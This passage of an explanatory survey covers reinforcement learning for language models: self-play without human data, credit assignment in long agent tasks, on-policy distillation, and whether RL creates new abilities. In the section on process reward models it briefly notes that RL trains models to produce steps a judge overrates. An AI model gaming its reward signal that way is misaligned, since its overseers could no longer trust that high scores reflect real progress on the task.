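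Self-play may be more useful as preparation for real data. A 24-million-parameter model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens to finish training on audio, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The self-play model also learned text faster. Its lead had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play itself, which ran for up to 34 billion tokens. That much extra training would make sense only if many later models started from the same self-play model. Cowsik and colleagues do not present the method as a replacement for natural data, and they suggest that self-play could also start from a model that has already learned something.

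### Should human text be the foundation?

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?*, Silver contrasts language models, which depend on human data and feedback, with AlphaZero, which surpassed people without either. The worry is that a system built on human knowledge inherits the limits of that knowledge, whereas learning from experience has no such limit and a better learner can generate more valuable experience.

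Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of its new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and will lead Ineffable's.

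In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe the company's approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." They say the system will discover everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, in "a world built to teach it". Sequoia's short profile, *Ineffable Intelligence*, also promises learning "without relying on human data". These are an investor's words, and the company may turn out to be more flexible.

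Sutton has taken a different route, cofounding Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. That objection would apply to SPADE's environments, and possibly to the world that Ineffable plans to build, so rejecting human text as the foundation still leaves open where the experience should come from.

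The first argument for starting with text is the zero-reward problem, which is worst for a model that produces random tokens. AlphaStar also played very badly when trained without human data. A sequence of simpler tasks could help the model improve, as it does in self-play, but a person or an algorithm has to find a sequence that leads to useful skills.

The rules of Go determine which moves are good, but the meanings of English words depend on how people use them. Two copies of a model that talk only to each other could therefore settle on a private code that works for them instead of learning English. *The data bottleneck that threatens to strangle scaling*, a forum post, makes a similar argument by comparing self-play to the way isolated groups develop dialects and more extreme opinions. An agent could instead learn English by interacting with people, but that would be slow, and it would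 still be learning from humans.

Self-play's main guarantee also doesn't hold outside games such as chess, where two players have exactly opposed interests. In those games, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is good against any opponent. Most useful work doesn't involve exactly opposed interests, and a model that does well with a copy of itself may still do poorly with a customer. Amplify Partners report that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for work on poker and Diplomacy, has said self-play is "so much harder to use in real world domains".

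Silver's best evidence is still Go, where AlphaGo Zero beat a version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. Supporters of text can point out that every general-purpose language model described so far was pretrained on human text, including R1-Zero, which was trained without demonstrations. Nobody appears to have trained a very large system without human data, so neither side's evidence shows what one could learn. Ineffable has the money to try but does not appear to have published any results yet.

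## How can one reward at the end of a long task teach the steps?

A single final reward can teach the steps of a long task if the model makes enough attempts, because good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But longer tasks tend to need more attempts, and each attempt takes more computation. So researchers have looked for ways to tell which steps mattered. Some estimate the chance of success at each point of an attempt, and others have a stronger model judge every token.

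### Blaming 200 steps for one mistake

Suppose an agent spends 200 steps trying to fix a bug. It finds the right file in the first 39 steps, deletes a vital configuration file at step 40, and then works sensibly for another 160 steps on a repair that now has almost no chance of succeeding. If the attempt fails and half the attempts in its group pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of −1 and makes all 200 steps less likely, including the 39 that found the right file. Working out which actions caused a result is called the credit assignment problem.

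In principle, averaging over many attempts separates useful steps from harmful ones. The search for the right file also occurs in successful attempts, which raise its probability again after a failure lowers it, while the deletion occurs mostly in failures. But the average is noisy because every step adds its own gradient, multiplied by the same reward. If only one of 200 steps decides the result, the other 199 add only noise, and the variance of a sum of unrelated terms grows with the number of terms. Reaching the accuracy of a one-step task would then take about 200 times as many attempts.

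Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, proved that the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and no step's gradient is too large on average. They also measured a "noise scale", which is roughly the number of attempts at which noise and signal are equally strong. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 when they lengthened the task from 5 actions to 200.

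### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, whereas next-token training gets a signal from every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* used this difference to predict that a model needs very little room to store what it learns from RL. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the results contained at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with about 3 million parameters, while leaving the 8-billion-parameter model itself unchanged, worked as well as training the whole model.

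In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit in total, and an agent's attempt might run to a million tokens.

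Even one bit is optimistic for hard tasks. *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, points out that a result is informative only if it is uncertain. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%. Showing the model the right answer would provide $-\log_2 p$ bits, or 6.6 at a success rate of 1%.

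The main reply is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining teaches has nothing to do with it. This would explain how RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. Patel's blog concedes the point, as does Ord, who notes that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. Another post, *sft v rl* (2025), argues that the limit comes from the choice of reward, since a reward for every token can carry information in proportion to the length of the attempt.

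The 2026 post also argues, less convincingly, that density can't be what matters, because next-token training on a model's own successful attempts has a signal at every token and still works less well than RL. The model wrote those tokens itself, so training on them adds only the information that the attempt passed. REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 is the same kind of training. Getting more information from an attempt requires a signal from another source.

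### Estimating the chance of success at each step

A value function, also called a critic, can supply some of that signal by carrying over what it learned from earlier attempts. PPO usually turns its estimates into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated control tasks:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

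Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimated final reward just before step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward after that step, which is zero until the end. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. From here on $\gamma$ is 1, so $\delta_t$ is the change in the estimated final reward during step $t$. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit or blame a step also gets for later changes.

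Suppose the value function puts the agent's chance of success at 50% until it deletes the configuration file and at 10% from then on. The attempt fails:

| Step | GRPO | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.95 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 39 | −1 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.5 |
| 40 (the deletion) | −1 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| 41 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| 200 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

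With $\lambda$ at 0, step 40 gets almost all the blame, but only because the value function was right. If its estimate had not dropped until the tests ran at step 180, step 180 would have gotten the blame instead. With $\lambda$ at 1, every step gets the actual result minus the estimate, so a poor estimate adds noise but doesn't bias training.

Long tasks make this choice harder. In a 200-step attempt with $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual result has only 0.004% of the weight in the first step's advantage, and the value function's estimates supply the rest. Length-adaptive GAE sets $\lambda = 1-1/(\alpha H)$ for an attempt of $H$ steps. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the result keeps at least about half the weight at every step, however long the attempt is.

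Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, taking up to 64 turns. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher. With 2,048 attempts, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, because averaging had already removed much of the noise that PPO's value function is meant to reduce. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342), but with 2,048 attempts GRPO took less time. The researchers ran each setting only once. They also trained the value function for 250 updates beforehand and gave it the hidden tests for each task, which not every project can do.

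### Why developers dropped the value function, and who brought it back

DeepSeek chose GRPO partly to save memory and partly because unfinished answers are hard to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason: a value function's early estimates are noisy enough to destabilise training.

Training without a value function can be unstable on long tasks. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the reward collapsed abruptly in GRPO runs, which don't use a value function. PPO was steadier but slower, because its value function needed a long warm-up.

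Some 2026 systems have brought the value function back. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, by which time the model may have changed. SAO makes one attempt per problem and learns from it as soon as it finishes. That leaves no group to compare against, so SAO needs a value function. It updates the value function twice for every policy update and freezes the layers that had made the value function's training unstable. When SAO calculates advantages, it skips the computer's replies, which the model didn't write.

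On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 29.8% after training with SAO. Part of the gain may come from fresher data. However, when Hou and colleagues replaced the value function with a running average of each problem's recent rewards, the results were clearly worse.

The coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, is also trained with PPO. Its value function can receive information that the agent never gets, such as test results, later turns and even the final outcome. AlphaStar's value function was likewise given the opponent's side of the game. But information about what happens later is riskier to include. Wei and colleagues explain that extra information is safe if it doesn't depend on the action being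 judged, and the outcome of an attempt does depend on it. In the extreme case, a value function given the outcome of a failed attempt predicts failure at every step, so no step looks like a mistake. The KAT-Coder report gives no comparison that would show how much this matters in practice.

A value function can also provide a signal before an attempt ends. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), who lead General Reasoning, argue that this will matter when attempts take weeks, because waiting for the final reward would leave training hardware idle. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value function learn more from each attempt, and that a generative critic, which writes its assessment as text, does best in the long run.

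The return to value functions is far from complete. DeepSeek-V4's specialist models were still trained with GRPO, which doesn't use one, and the July 2026 blog post on RL's efficiency says that value functions perform poorly in language models. Both sides could be right about their own settings, since a developer who can run thousands of attempts per update has less need for a value function.

### Starting again from the middle

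Another way to find out whether step 40 was a mistake is to go back and try. A method called VinePPO restores the agent's situation at an intermediate point $s$, lets it finish the task $K$ times, and uses the average reward as the value:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

A step's advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it. Estimating these values from continuations requires no learned value function, and the estimates are right on average, but they are noisy and take a lot of computation. With eight continuations from each of two points where the agent succeeds half the time, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so only serious mistakes stand out. Running eight continuations before every step of a 200-step task would take about 800 times as much work as the original attempt.

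Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, therefore restart only from selected points and combine the results with a learned value function:

$$\tilde V(s)=\frac{\kappa V(s)+n\,\bar G(s)}{\kappa+n}$$

$\bar G(s)$ is the average result of $n$ continuations, and $\kappa$ is the number of continuations the learned estimate counts as. With $\kappa$ at 1, an estimate of 50% followed by three failures gives 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%. Like tree search in games, FOCUS is selective, restarting where one more continuation should reduce the error most. It can restart only at points where the agent condenses its history into a summary to save space. The results also train the value function.

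Jiang and colleagues gave each method the same amount of text to generate per update (accuracy in per cent, Qwen3.5-9B):

| Method | Web-style research (BrowseComp-Plus) | Applying legal rules (DeonticBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.7 | 45.9 |
| VinePPO | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| FOCUS | 55.4 | 56.5 |

VinePPO scored lower than GRPO on both, so complete attempts were a better use of the budget than restarts without careful selection. The main comparison leaves out PPO with an ordinary value function, so it is hard to tell how much the restarts add. On a 27-billion-parameter model, FOCUS led GRPO by only two points on the legal tasks, which could be chance. Restarting also requires a situation that software can restore, which also limits tree search.

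### Comparing choices made in the same state

GRPO compares attempts that share a prompt. If several attempts also pass through the same later state, training can compare what they did there. The advantage of attempt $i$'s action in state $s$ is then

$$A_i(s)=R_i-\frac{1}{|G(s)|}\sum_{j\in G(s)}R_j$$

where $G(s)$ is the set of attempts that reached $s$ and $R_j$ is the final reward of attempt $j$. Suppose ten attempts reach the same page of an online shop. Five open the product's details and four of those succeed. The other five buy at once, and only one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so opening the details gets an average advantage of +0.3 and buying at once gets −0.3.

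This adds almost no computation, because it needs neither a value function nor extra attempts. But it works only where attempts reach the same state, as they may on a website with few pages. Two agents editing a large code repository will rarely have exactly the same files and history after 40 steps, and a state that only one attempt reaches gives an advantage of zero. The KAT-Coder team considers such "anchor-state" variants of GRPO too coarse and noisy for long tasks, though its report contains no measurements of them.

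### Scoring the steps themselves

A process reward model judges whether each step was a good one, without waiting for the result. Training can add its scores to the final reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{outcome}}+w\sum_t q(s_t,a_t)$$

where $q$ is the score for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $w$ is its weight. A failed attempt can then still earn something for sound early work. The idea became prominent through work on mathematical reasoning rather than games, where the result of the game was usually enough.

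KAT-Coder's version judges habits that the team found in failed attempts, such as skipping the relevant tests after a repair. An off-the-shelf model didn't apply these criteria reliably, so the team trained a judge with RL on past attempts in which people had marked the violations. If people marked at least one violation, the judge's reward is

$$\frac{\text{violations correctly found}}{\text{violations marked by people}}-\lambda\times\text{false alarms}$$

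where $\lambda$ is now the penalty for a false alarm. Simpler rules reward a failed attempt for finding the relevant files or passing some of the tests. The team says its rewards as a whole raised the success rate and shortened interactions, but it doesn't measure the judge's contribution separately.

The main weakness of judging individual steps is that a step can look good without leading to success, and RL will train the model to produce steps that the judge overrates. It is also hard to define a good step. For example, an agent that explores a dead end and rules it out may have done useful work. DeepSeek had trouble training a model to judge individual steps.

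Better credit assignment can't correct a wrong result, either. The KAT-Coder team had first blamed the RL algorithm for collapses in training. In an early audit, it found that about 16% of attempts contained a failure of the test environment rather than the agent. After the team reduced this share to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation is the closest fusion of next-token training and RL, because a teacher scores every token that the student writes. The student minimises the reverse KL divergence:

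$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log p_t(y_t)-\log q_t(y_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_t(y_t)$ is the student's probability for the token it generated at position $t$, and $q_t(y_t)$ is the teacher's probability for the same token after the same text. The loss is zero only when the two models agree. "Reverse" means the average is over text the student generates. Ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's text, so the student isn't trained to recover from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make.

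Each token's reward is the log-ratio given earlier, $\log q_t(y_t)-\log p_t(y_t)$. Suppose a student has to calculate 2 + 3 × 4 and starts by writing "5 ×", having wrongly added first:

| Token | Student's probability, p | Teacher's probability, q | Reward, log q − log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5% | −2.30 |
| × | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |

The teacher's score penalises the "5" rather than the "×", which is a sensible continuation once the "5" has been written. A reward for the final answer would have penalised both tokens equally. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows the same pattern in a real answer, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to its wrong final answer but not the final answer itself.

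AlphaZero does something similar, but its teacher is its own search, so it never needs an outside one.

Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. The lab also trained a model with RL for 70 updates, then used it to teach a copy of the original model, which caught up in fewer than ten updates. The lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL training. In both cases, distillation passed on a skill using less compute, but someone first had to train the teacher with RL or another method.

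The method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues name Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers describe this method or a similar one.

### Teachers and outcome rewards together

The quality of a teacher's scores depends on how well it can judge the student's text. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises research showing that the token-by-token estimate is brittle on long tasks. During a long attempt, the student may also reach situations that are unfamiliar to the teacher, so KAT-Coder's developers adjust each token's weight to allow for this drift. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn that a teacher with different underlying knowledge can damage the student's existing knowledge.

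A bigger teacher is not necessarily a better one. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student in several ways with the same set of mathematics problems. The distilled students first trained on their teacher's answers, then on their own:

| Training | Score on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9 |
| Distillation, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 71.5 |
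| Distillation, 14-billion-parameter teacher | 72.8 |
| Distillation, 8-billion-parameter teacher after GRPO | 79.3 |
| Distillation, 14-billion-parameter teacher after GRPO | 78.6 |

Distillation beat direct RL only when the teacher had been trained with RL on the problems. The comparison controlled for the number of problems but not for compute, and RL on a larger teacher takes more compute. Outcome rewards also helped after distillation. In a version of the experiment that set aside half of the problems, GRPO on that half raised the distilled student from 75.4% to 78.5%.

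Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead combine the two signals in one objective:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

This is the usual KL penalty with the teacher in place of the reference model. For a plain expected reward, the earlier formula for the optimum therefore still applies, and the best policy is proportional to the teacher's probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the value Ramos and colleagues use. The optimum is then correct 83% of the time, so the student can in principle overtake its teacher. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which makes this approximate.)

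With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, their recipe raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on RULER, a test of handling long texts, from 64.5% to 74.8%. At the longest setting, 128,000 tokens, the score rose from 11.0% to 44.5%. Those gains include the effect of an initial SFT stage, but Ramos and colleagues also report that the combined objective was more stable and effective than GRPO or distillation alone. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, so these results are little evidence of how well the recipe would train an agent that has to make hundreds of decisions in a row. Miles, a training library described by LMSYS (2026), can run distillation alone or together with RL.

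## Does reward training create abilities or strengthen existing ones?

Reward training can both create abilities and strengthen existing ones. In mathematics and programming, it mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On unfamiliar tasks, it can raise success from almost never to almost always, provided the model gets some reward at the start. Researchers disagree about which effect is typical, partly because they allow different numbers of attempts before calling a problem unsolved.

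### The case for strengthening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of models before and after RL. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual problems. The largest $k$ was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the test.

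The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before RL) caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k$ = 128. One GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model shows how the two measures moved apart (all scores in per cent):

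| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Making the RL model's output more random recovered only part of the lost coverage.

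By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model given next-token training on DeepSeek-R1's answers had clearly higher coverage than its base model throughout, because those answers contained solutions from outside the base model.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from reward, but it had no such limit. RL on text needs pretraining to find any rewards, but Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining also limits RL, because a pretrained model's attempts rarely differ much from what it already tends to write.

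### The case for new abilities

One reply is that most RL runs are too short and narrow to create new abilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run, using NVIDIA's ProRL, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The run used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the answers varied, the developers let rare tokens gain probability faster than PPO normally allows. They also added a small KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with the current one. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

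ProRL's developers reported that it could solve puzzles the starting model could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL still solved more than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

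A clearer example of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none in 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which raised the rate of full solutions slightly, to less than 1%. When they returned to rewarding only full solutions, the success rate changed little for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

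Partial credit worked here because a program can pass some tests without passing all of them. It didn't help on Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search task, so denser rewards don't always help. In Sun and colleagues' wider tests, RL-trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

### How both can be right

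Suppose RL changes a model's success rates on three problems as follows:

| Problem | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| C | 0.01% | 20% | 2.5% | 100% |

On a test made up of A and B, average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 40% while pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On a test made up of A and C, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50% and pass@256 from 51% to 100%, so RL seems to have created an ability.

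The model can get worse at problem B because it uses the same parameters for every problem. Only 15% of sets of sixteen attempts at B include a success, so most updates come from other problems and may favour an approach that doesn't work on B. On problem C, the model needs help, such as partial credit or easier versions, before it succeeds often enough to learn.

Even for C, the base model would have had about a 95% chance of at least one success in 30,000 attempts before training. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any answer. Whether RL "created" an ability therefore depends on how rarely a model must succeed before we say it lacks that ability.

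### How RL can make a rare solution common

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* analyses a case in which RL only strengthens what is there, yet turns guessing into perfect accuracy. The task is parity. Given $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, the model has to output their product. In the training text, a share $p$ of the answers are long and give the running product after each number. The others give only the final result. For the input −1, +1, −1, the long answer is −1, −1, +1 and the short answer is +1. The argument has four steps:

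1. The long answers are easy to learn, because each step only multiplies the last result by the next number. The short ones are extremely hard when $d$ is large, because changing any one number flips the result and no smaller group of numbers gives a clue. The model can only guess, and is right half the time.
2. Next-token training reproduces the proportions in the text. The model therefore writes a long, correct answer with probability $p$ and a short guess with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is 25%, it is right 62.5% of the time.
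3. Now suppose the software always picks the most likely next token. All the long answers and half the short guesses begin by repeating the first input number. After that token, the chance that the answer continues is
$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$
This is above one half only if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the model always stops after one token and is right only half the time.
4. RL keeps the correct answers, which means all the long ones and half the short ones. The new share of long answers is again $2p/(1+p)$, so the odds of a long answer double with each round.

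The share of long answers starts at 1% and rises over six rounds to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 39.3%. After the sixth round it is above one third, and always picking the most likely token gives the right answer every time. The same selection could help explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer during RL.

The proof covers a simplified linear model, trained with a version of STaR that checks every step of a long answer. It assumes that the training text already contains correct long answers and that their share does not shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. Small transformers behaved similarly in experiments. With 50 input numbers and 25% long answers, they still performed at chance after about 10 million examples of next-token training. RL then brought them to perfect accuracy with a tiny fraction as many examples, though it sometimes failed if it began too early.

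The benefit of RL depends on the assumptions. With only 11 or 12 input numbers, next-token training eventually succeeded by itself. In a test on multiplying seven-digit numbers, where 10% of the answers showed the working, the model never learned to produce the long answers that included it, so RL had none to reinforce.

### What earlier training has to supply

Nobody knows exactly what a large model saw in pretraining, which makes it hard to say what RL added. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. It counts an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer are right.

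In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not give the same benefit. The researchers recommend choosing problems that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

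A second experiment changed where the stories were set, such as in a zoo or a school. Pretraining covered a setting only with two-operation examples, and RL then included hard problems in that setting. When those examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve the hard problems, but at 1% it produced large gains.

With the same total compute, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using 20% of the compute for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond those in pretraining, while using 80% worked better on the hardest problems.

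Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$. RL then helped them learn to compute $f(g(x))$, which earlier training had left out. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills made models good at each skill but did not reliably help them solve problems that needed both.

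The choice of which tasks to reward may explain some of this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but RL on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

Rewarding combinations isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the separate skills improved from RL on chains of three to five problems only if SFT had included chains of two. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had a similar result with chains of four operations on strings of text. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy, while SFT on combinations reached about 40% and RL then raised this to 50%. The zero-reward problem could explain both results.

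### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or appearance of the tasks. The RL models handled the changes, while the SFT models seemed to have memorised the training rules. But the RL models had first been trained with SFT, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format.

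Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a less consistent pattern in models that work with images and text. The table gives average scores on four tests of visual mathematics, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
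| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, on the three weaker models, and combining them worked best on all four. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as RL on 20,000. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT also transferred better to problems without images, which contradicts the slogan that RL generalizes better than SFT. However, the demonstrations came partly from a 32-billion-parameter model, so SFT had help from a stronger teacher and RL did not.

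The choice of training examples also affects how well a model generalises. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually generalises better, but proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. RL's advantage is a common result of particular data and settings rather than a fixed property of the two objectives.

### Why RL may forget less

RL also tends to damage a model's other abilities less than SFT does. Yu and colleagues cite work by Huan and colleagues in which RL on mathematics helped with other kinds of task, while SFT made models worse at tasks that don't need reasoning.

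In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that on-policy RL forgets less because, among the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The prime-number example, where the model began with 30% on 23 and 10% on 29, shows why this could happen. Keeping only the model's correct answers gives 75% on 23 and 25% on 29, at a KL divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.92, from the original. No policy that is always correct is closer. SFT on demonstrations that all answer 29 would also make the model always correct, but at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30.

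If this explanation is right, the protection comes from training on the model's own answers, so SFT on its own correct answers should also provide it. The protection does not always hold, however. Song and colleagues' unified models retained more general knowledge when RL included some ordinary text, and the model trained with ProRL could no longer find many solutions that its starting model could.

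### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k doesn't show how reliably a model finds a correct answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this precise with Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of attempts succeed. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At $k$ = 256, half of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 0.27%. A model gets nearly full credit for a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts, but that success rate is of little use without a way to recognise the correct answer.

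Some successes over many attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME within 8,192 attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. That gap is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model with more varied answers also makes more varied guesses.

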